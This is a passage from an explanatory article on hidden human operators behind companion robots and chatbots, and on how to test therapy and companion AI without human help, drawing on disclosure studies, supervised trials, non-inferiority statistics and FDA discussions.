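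This is evidence about the effect of believing that a conversation partner is a machine. It suggests that people can benefit from a sympathetic conversation even if they think the sympathy comes from a machine, but it gives no evidence that a machine could provide it. Ho acknowledges that the work "assumes that chatbots can respond just as well as humans can", which was not possible with the technology of the time.

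Later accounts have not always distinguished participants who talked to a chatbot from those who only believed they did. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* accurately describes the benefits as occurring whether participants *believed* they were talking to an AI or a human. *Replika in the Metaverse* quotes the finding that "participants who disclosed to chatbots" benefited as much as those who disclosed to a person, and uses it to discuss relationships with real companion software. That passage gives no indication that the chatbots were people.

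The experiment was also too small to show that the benefits were equal. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two benefits would be roughly ±0.8 standard deviations on a single rating. The chatbot label could have reduced the benefit considerably without the study detecting it.

Ho's doctoral research, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), gives another reason for caution. It mainly examined whether the kind of reply mattered as well as the partner's supposed identity. Some replies validated the person's feelings and others dismissed them. Immediate reactions depended only on the kind of reply, but the partner's supposed identity affected how people disclosed and how they felt later.

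A hidden person supplied good replies in the 2018 experiment. If the immediate benefits depend on such replies, the results would carry over to a real chatbot only if it could reply about as well. Even then, the longer-term effects might differ.

### Who wrote the message, and who the reader thinks wrote it

Language models have made it possible to test that condition. To do so, researchers need to vary who writes a message independently of who the reader believes wrote it, much as Gratch's team did with Ellie.

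Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, separated the effect of who wrote a partner's answers from the effect of who participants were told their partner was. In one experiment, 334 students in Germany answered eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, and read a partner's answer after each one. Either real students or PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023 that is now well out of date, had written the partner's answers in advance. The team told half the participants that their partner was a person and half that it was an AI. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles.

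| Average closeness | Participants thought their partner was a person | Participants thought their partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the answers | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI wrote the answers | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

(The figures in the last column follow from the published averages for each writer and each label.)

Across human and AI writers, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. People also wrote less when they thought they were dealing with an AI, averaging 182 words instead of 198. The label seems to have lowered closeness more for the AI's answers than for the human ones, but the statistical test was inconclusive (p = 0.155).

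The supposed chatbot in the 2018 experiment belongs in the top right of the table, because a person wrote its messages and participants thought it was a machine. An honestly labelled companion app belongs in the bottom right. The two averages are almost the same, and the 95% range for their difference extends a little over half a point either way. In this task, replacing the hidden person with software seems to have made little or no difference. Ho's assumption that a chatbot could reply as well as a person was unrealistic in 2018 but is much more reasonable now, at least for short written answers.

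It is still an assumption for a real companion. PaLM 2 never saw what the participants wrote, so it did not have to detect that someone was upset or keep track of what they had said earlier. The exchange took about 15 minutes, and the team excluded people with mental health problems. A small study can also easily miss the effect of a label. If half of Ho's 98 participants heard each label, that experiment had only about one chance in four of detecting an effect as large as Kleinert's.

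Other experiments found a similar pattern for empathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard* that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they realised an AI had written to them. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard when both kinds of message were accurately labelled, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

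*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 people, that tested the effect of labeling a message as human or AI. All the messages were AI-generated, but people rated them as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. This is strong evidence that belief about who wrote a message affects its ratings by itself. The studies can't establish how people's writing compares with AI's, because they included no messages written by people.

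Given these results, companion software will tend to seem warmer in a demonstration where viewers think a person is writing than it will to customers who know it is software. A person secretly writing as the AI may no longer improve the wording much, but can still respond to danger or notice that a joke has gone wrong.

High ratings don't guarantee that people will want the product, either, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates. The paper also describes an experiment in which people found supposedly human replies less empathetic the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. A service that combines human and AI writing may therefore benefit less from advertising its human staff.

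The effect of a label on what people reveal is less consistent. Gratch's participants reported less fear of being judged when they thought a computer controlled Ellie. But in an experiment with a real chatbot, covered in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people disclosed more when they thought it was a person. In the *Digital Confessions* experiment, 286 participants reported disclosures of similar intimacy to a chatbot and to a human. Before applying these results to a product, a reader should check who wrote the chatbot's replies and whether the study measured what people said or only how they felt about saying it.

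### Telling people that a robot has an operator

*Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people treat a robot differently when they know that someone is controlling it. Each of 29 adults played the board game Connect 4 against a computer while a small humanoid robot suggested moves. An operator sitting behind the participant controlled the robot every time. At the start, the robot told 11 people that a human was controlling it, told nine that it was fully autonomous, and told the other nine nothing.

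The groups did not differ clearly in how much they liked or trusted the robot, or in how intelligent they thought it was. This led the team to suggest that researchers may not always need to hide the operator. But many participants did not believe what the robot had told them:

| What the robot told people | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a person controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls it | 3 | 3 | 5 |
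| It is autonomous | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only three of the 11 people who were told about the operator believed it, so the similar ratings can't show that knowing about an operator makes no difference. A comparison between groups this small would also usually fail to detect a difference of less than about one standard deviation.

Behaviour did differ in places. After the game, the robot asked participants to prove that they were human, and people put more effort into their answers if the robot had claimed to be autonomous (p = 0.039). Nasir and colleagues suggest this is because explaining your humanity to another human seems silly. How often people followed the robot's advice also showed borderline differences, but only in some rounds and between some groups, so these could easily be chance.

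A disclosure made by the robot itself may be too weak. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues used one that was much harder to doubt. Their 33 participants looked after a friend's imaginary cat with help from Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. An operator controlled Pepper in both groups, but the experimenters told 16 participants that it was autonomous. They told the other 17 that a person controlled it, showed them the control room, and had the operator come in to adjust the robot before each task.

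People who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 compared with 5.16). This makes some sense, since a machine that passes on someone else's words can hardly be sincere itself. But the team found no clear difference in the other three measures of trust, in three ratings of Pepper's social qualities, or in five kinds of behaviour. If the 12 tests were independent and there were no real differences, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one result this strong. The operator's repeated visits might also have made the robot seem less sincere, whatever people believed about its autonomy.

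Knowing about the operator did not make people noticeably more careful. When participants held up a bottle labelled as diluted cleaning solution, Pepper approved it for the cat's bowl. Of the people who thought Pepper was autonomous, 13 of 16 filled the bowl, compared with 11 of 17 who knew about the operator. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. People may also have assumed that nobody would let them harm a real cat.

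Finding out about the operator later can have a stronger effect. Nasir and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Tozadore and others in which children rated a robot as less intelligent after learning that a person was operating it, even though its behaviour had not changed.

### Impressing care-home residents

A demonstration can win people over before they see what a robot does alone. *Wizard of Oz*, by Manavi, Carros and colleagues at the University of Siegen in Germany, describes their work with Pepper, a robot they have used in care homes since 2017. They built a web page from which a researcher could move the robot, type words for it to speak or choose from about 20 prepared phrases. They write that they often operated the robot "to impress older adults in the care home" and show them its fun side. They still call operating it this way a "game-changer" when people meet the robot for the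 first time.

The researchers preferred to operate the robot from the same room, where residents and staff could usually see them at the computer. The page they used to control it had no access to the robot's camera or microphone. In most cases they told people what they were doing. Even so, a resident may see a person with a laptop without realising that this person is choosing the robot's words. The researchers recommend explaining to residents, nurses and managers which parts a person controls and which the robot does by itself.

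The team also had good reasons to step in. Pepper often failed to hear small girls, even when they spoke clearly, and other companies' speech recognition did not solve the problem. The children became frustrated, and the team worried that being ignored in front of a group could damage their confidence or feel like discrimination. An operator could type an encouraging reply and keep the activity going.

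This help was probably good for the children, but it hid a serious fault from anyone judging the robot. A manager who watched such a session might conclude that Pepper could include quiet children or residents with weak voices. These people would be the first it failed once the researchers left. Manavi and colleagues report that their help often led people to keep talking to the robot and even to like it, and they raise the concern that this liking is a result of manipulation.

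A fairer demonstration would have two parts. In the first, the operator could show what the team hopes the robot will eventually do. In the second, the operator would close the laptop, and the same residents would try the same activities with the robot running on its own. The second part would add perhaps 20 minutes, and a manager would learn much more from it.

### Are operators just a stage of development?

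The main defence of using human operators is that they are temporary. This is convincing when a team uses what the operator learns to build software that can take over, as Kelley did with his calendar program. Presto could also point to some progress, since its pilot version cut the share of orders needing an agent from 100% to about 70%. A buyer should ask for the share of human work at several dates. If that share has hardly changed in two years, the operators may be permanent.

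A permanent operator can be acceptable. Gizmodo reported that Presto's new chief executive told investors that human agents would "always play a role in ensuring order accuracy". A companion might be safer with people behind it, and the staff in the therapy trials were there for that reason. Those people are then part of the product, so the buyer has to judge whether the company can afford to keep them.

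A small demonstration gives little idea of what it would cost to have people operate a companion product for all its customers. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 users who each talk to their companion for half an hour a day. If a person handles every conversation, the company needs 50,000 hours of work a day, or 6,250 eight-hour shifts. Twenty staff could easily provide the same service to a hundred test users, who might all truthfully report excellent conversations, but the company could not offer that service to most of its customers.

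The case against hidden operators rests partly on the harm done when a robot fails to meet people's expectations. Rosén, Billing and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*, argue that participants need to understand a robot's actual capabilities, because robots that later fall short can lose people's trust. They suggest that researchers may have a duty to be open about those capabilities. This is an ethical argument, and there is little direct evidence of lasting harm. The children in Tozadore's study rated their robot lower, but a lower rating does not show that they were harmed.

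Overstating a system's abilities can do more harm with a companion than with a drive-through ordering system, because people may rely on the companion. A disappointed drive-through customer can repeat the order. But someone who has seen a robot with a hidden operator respond tactfully to a widow's grief may leave the robot with a lonely parent and visit less often. If the robot changes the subject or doesn't answer once it runs without the operator, the parent is left with fewer visits and little comfort from the robot.

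Hidden operators in companion products also raise a privacy problem. A user may confide in a machine precisely because they think no person will hear. If someone is listening, the company has learned something the user might never have told a stranger. A good reply doesn't change this, and could make it worse by encouraging the user to reveal more.

Disclosure can largely solve the privacy problem if it comes before the conversation, because users can then decide what to say. Disclosure afterwards helps much less. Kleinert and colleagues emailed their participants the truth two weeks after data collection ended, so the earliest participants may have waited almost four months. The delay probably did little harm after a 15-minute exchange between supposed students, but learning the truth could be a serious shock for someone who had spent those months growing attached to a companion.

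Disclosure does much less to improve the evidence. A viewer who knows that a person chose the robot's words still doesn't know what the robot would have said. Nasir's experiment suggests that even an honest notice may not change what people believe. A phrase such as "human-assisted AI" could describe one correction a week or a person typing every reply. A companion app would do better to state before the first message that a person can read the conversation, and roughly how many of the replies, if any, that person writes.

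## Testing the system without help

A developer who wants to claim that a companion or therapy system works unassisted eventually has to run it without help. Doing this straight after a study with a hidden operator could endanger users, so removing the help in stages is safer.

| Step | Main choice | Cost | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Which software, instructions and equipment to test | Improvements have to wait | The model changes halfway through |
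| Use recorded and simulated conversations | Which dangers to include, and who scores the replies | Clinicians' time | Every simulated user states the danger plainly |
| Let it run while staff watch | How much danger justifies stepping in | Someone has to watch every session | Staff step in early or give help that nobody records |
| Compare it at random with the supervised version | How large a loss is acceptable | Hundreds of people per group | Sessions that broke down are missing from the results |
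| Monitor it after release | How many ordinary conversations to review | Permanent staff, and some loss of privacy | Staff read only the conversations that raised an alarm |

### Freezing the version

The language model, its instructions, the safety filters, the speech recogniser, the rules for when to speak and anything else that affects users should stay the same until the test ends. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a similar view in a discussion paper from August 2026. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account of it by the consultancy Innolitics, says developers should evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not just the model inside it.

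The version of a system being tested can easily change during a study, as happened with Google's medical chatbot AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients of a Boston clinic describe their symptoms to AMIE by text before an urgent-care appointment. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become slow, so the team replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team expected very little loss of quality and may well be right, but the results combine two systems, with only 50 conversations for each.

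A developer that rents its model from another company may not control when the model changes. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. A team that finds a dangerous fault during a trial should fix it, but the repaired system is a new version, so its count of safe sessions restarts from zero.

### Recorded and simulated conversations

The team can start by playing recordings from the hidden-operator study to the system and having clinicians score its replies blind. FDA's paper also describes "shadow deployment", in which the software runs during real care and the team records its output without letting it affect any patient.

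Few recordings contain an emergency, so the team also needs simulated ones. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) evaluated VERA-MH, a set of simulated tests from the mental health company Spring Health. Language models played ten invented users, most at some risk of suicide, in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots that are now out of date. Clinicians and an automated judge both scored the conversations. In half of them, according to the judge, the chatbot did not properly check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. It would be unethical to collect 45 such failures in a trial with real patients.

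The automated judge was useful but missed some dangerous behaviour. It caught 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians considered to have high potential for harm, depending on which language model did the judging. The clinicians disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time.

The simulated users were a bigger weakness. Their instructions specified how openly they should talk about suicide, but clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. If a simulated user is supposed to hint at suicide but mentions it outright, the chatbot gets a much easier test than the team planned. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) addresses this by having clinicians choose what to vary within a scenario, such as how much a teenager reveals or whether they accept help.

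Realistic wording seems easier to achieve. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians rated only 1% of 488 simulated exchanges as clearly artificial. But their ratings of worrying chatbot behaviour correlated only moderately with an automated judge's (r = 0.49), so a team should have clinicians read at least a sample of the conversations.

Even convincing simulations can fail to show how people use a system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model's help. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure. A good result in simulation is therefore enough to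 justify a supervised trial with people, but not to release the system.

### Staff who watch and hold back

In a supervised trial, the system sends every reply itself. Staff watch live and intervene only when the danger passes a threshold the team set in advance. In the AMIE study, physicians watched over a shared screen and could stop a conversation for any of four reasons: immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. They stopped none of the 100 conversations.

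That zero excludes some of the help the supervisors gave. On three occasions, a supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the supervisor also answered the patient's concerns and corrected any errors before the patient rated AMIE. The favourable ratings may therefore partly reflect the conversation with a doctor.

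The 100 conversations also leave out 14 of the 114 patients who started. The system failed for five of them, and seven had technical problems of their own or departed from the study's procedure. The other two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Because Brodeur and colleagues report these numbers, readers can calculate that the system failed for about 4% of those who started. A therapy trial could copy much of their method, but their results provide little evidence about therapy because they excluded mental health complaints.

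A good threshold for intervening describes something supervisors can see or hear, such as a user stating a plan for suicide or the machine recommending a dangerous dose. A threshold such as "potential for clinical harm" leaves more to judgement, so a cautious supervisor may act several turns before a relaxed one. The team can measure how much supervisors differ before the trial, in the same way it would measure agreement between operators.

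During the trial, supervisors who want to step in before the threshold is reached could press a private button instead. The next few replies will show whether the system recovers by itself. If the log contains interventions with no stated reason, or one supervisor intervenes far more often than the others, staff are probably stepping in too early.

### What staff cannot ethically observe

A supervisor who sees someone in danger has to step in, so nobody finds out what would have happened without the intervention. No trial design can remove this gap, so the safety of an unassisted system can be only partly observed.

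One cautious solution is to count every safety intervention as a failure of the machine. In an invented trial with 1,000 users, staff step in to protect 12 people and later learn that they missed a thirteenth, who came to serious harm. Without staff, anywhere from 1 to 13 of these people might have been harmed. Counting the 12 interventions and the missed case as failures gives a rate of 1.3%. This is deliberately harsh, since some of the 12 would probably have been fine, but the true rate could still be higher because staff may have missed other cases.

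The machine can help narrow this range by writing the reply it would have sent when the supervisor took over. Suppose clinicians, scoring blind, find that 4 of the 12 replies were dangerous. Those four are clear failures of the machine. The other eight remain uncertain because a good first reply doesn't show that the conversation would have ended well. Simulated users could continue each conversation many times, which might expose more faults, but their messages would only be guesses at what the real person would have said.

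Counting interventions as failures could tempt a company's own staff to wait too long before helping. Supervisors should therefore be independent of the developer and lose nothing by intervening. A referral to an outside crisis line shouldn't count as a failure if the finished product will make the same referral by itself, because the system is then working as intended.

### Comparing supervised and unassisted versions

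If the supervised trial goes well, the team can randomly assign people to a supervised version or to the same software without routine help. Staff correct poor replies and encourage users in the supervised group, but watch only for danger in the other. Both groups should get the same reminders and questionnaires. The difference in outcomes then estimates the effect of routine help, but not of emergency help, which both groups have.

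Simply failing to find a difference would not be enough here either. A non-inferiority test requires the team to decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The unassisted version passes only if the whole 95% range for the difference excludes a loss that large. For an outcome such as a depression score, with the margin in standard deviations, the approximate number of people needed is

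**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²**

With the 1.96, a version that is worse by exactly the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. With the 0.84, a version that is truly as good has an 80% chance of passing, which is the test's power. For a margin of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people per group.

With 392 people per group, the 95% range extends about 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the result. An unassisted version that does 0.05 worse passes, because its range runs from 0.19 worse to 0.09 better, but one that does 0.08 worse fails, because its range reaches 0.22 worse.

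| Margin | True loss without help | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | None | 392 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | About 700 |
| 0.13 | None | About 930 |
| 0.10 | None | About 1,570 |

A margin of 0.2 standard deviations may be too generous for therapy chatbots. In the meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues, the chatbots' average advantage for depression was 0.26 standard deviations. If the supervised version had that advantage, an unassisted version could lose about three-quarters of it and still be within the margin. To show that the unassisted version kept at least half of the benefit, a trial would need a margin of 0.13 and more than twice as many people.

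Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that in an online therapy programme, social anxiety fell almost as much when AI gave the feedback as when a therapist did. That is encouraging, but to judge whether the results are close enough, readers need to know how much smaller an improvement with AI would be acceptable and what range of differences is consistent with the data.

Sloppy work is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because it tends to make the groups look alike. Suppose the unassisted version is 0.25 standard deviations worse, but staff quietly give half of its users the full help. The measured gap would shrink to about 0.125, and a version that should have failed could pass a large trial. Leaving out users whose sessions broke down has a similar effect, so the main analysis should include everyone the team assigned to each group.

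### How many safe sessions are enough?

If the true chance of harm in each session is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none. For rare events, that rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation often called the rule of three.

| Sessions with no harm | Highest rate that still fits | Harms this would allow in a million sessions |
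|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

AMIE's 100 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a stop rate of up to about 3%. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions would take about 30,000 sessions without harm, or about 47,000 sessions if one harm occurred. At half an hour each, watching 30,000 sessions would take 15,000 hours. Sessions in which someone stepped in can't be counted as harm-free, because the calculation would then describe the supervised system.

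These figures assume independent sessions. If 30 people have ten sessions each, the 300 sessions may amount to closer to 30 independent observations, because someone who is safe in one session will probably be safe in the next. Similarly, running ten simulated users 3,000 times each would not provide 30,000 independent tests.

Most sessions also involve no danger, so they don't test the machine's response to it. If one session in a hundred includes a person at risk, only about 300 of 30,000 sessions test that response. Even if the machine handled all 300 safely, it might still fail up to 1% of people at risk. Developers should report the number of risky sessions as well as the total.

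### After release

Monitoring can find problems too rare for any affordable trial to detect, provided staff also read conversations that raised no alarm. Suppose a service has a million such conversations in a month, and reviewers find no missed danger in a random sample of 3,000. By the rule of three, up to 1,000 of the million could still contain a missed danger, at 95% confidence. The company also needs follow-up surveys and an easy way to report harm, because a transcript won't show what a user did afterwards.

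Reading conversations later for research doesn't help the people in them, so the system is still unassisted. If staff also contact users who seem to be in danger, the company should describe the released product as supervised.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted the chatbot evaluated in steps, starting with clinician oversight. They asked for studies that exclude few people, compare the chatbot with something stronger than a waiting list, and measure how often it misses a safety event.

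Members were much more cautious about selling it without a prescription. They would consider this only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed, and wanted evidence equivalent to that for supervised use. They thought the risk was substantially greater if the chatbot also made the diagnosis. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that trials may need to show that the autonomous device "performs as well as a device that has human involvement". A non-inferiority trial would be the natural way to show this, although the summary doesn't give a margin.

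Professional bodies at the meeting also wanted people to stay involved. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association called for human oversight and said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. That claim is fair for unassisted treatment, though it seems to understate the evidence for Therabot, which had already done well in a randomised trial. Speakers for the Society for Digital Mental Health said such tools should add to clinicians' work and not replace it.

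A rule that requires oversight can still be weak if it doesn't specify how much. One committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting such a rule with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company's app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation raises concerns, replied that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

FDA's 2026 discussion paper covers generative AI in medical devices more broadly. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's paper treats risk as generally rising as software becomes more autonomous and its mistakes have worse consequences. Innolitics lists five ways to confirm that a device works in practice: tests on past patient data, shadow deployment, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective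 studies. FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study, so it has not made the committee's idea of comparing autonomous and supervised versions a general requirement.

The paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to developers, supports this because trials test one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued at the 2025 meeting that developers must deal with changes in a model's behaviour before release as well. His argument is stronger for therapy systems, because monitoring would discover a dangerous failure only after it had affected users. Monitoring is a better substitute for trials when mistakes are mild and easy to reverse.

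None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app maker, reports that FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative AI product for a mental health condition at the end of September 2026.

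### Wording the claim

A claim should name the version, the people who used it and any human help they had. These model sentences use invented results:

| Evidence | What a developer could fairly write |
|---|---|
| Operated study | "People enjoyed talking to the companion while a hidden person chose its replies. We have not tested it without that person." |
| Recorded or simulated conversations | "Clinicians found no dangerous replies in 500 simulated conversations with version 2. No real users took part." |
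| Live trial with staff watching | "Version 2 wrote every reply to 300 users. Staff watched throughout and stepped in to protect four of them." |
| Non-inferiority trial | "Without routine human help, version 2 reduced depression nearly as much as the supervised version, within a margin of 0.13 standard deviations fixed in advance. Staff still handled emergencies." |
| Monitored release | "In six months, 40,000 adults used version 2 with nobody stepping in. Reviewers later read 3,000 random conversations and found two dangerous replies." |
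| Large study of rare harms | "We followed up 30,000 adults after one unassisted session each with version 2 and found no serious harm, so the rate for similar users is probably below 1 in 10,000 sessions." |
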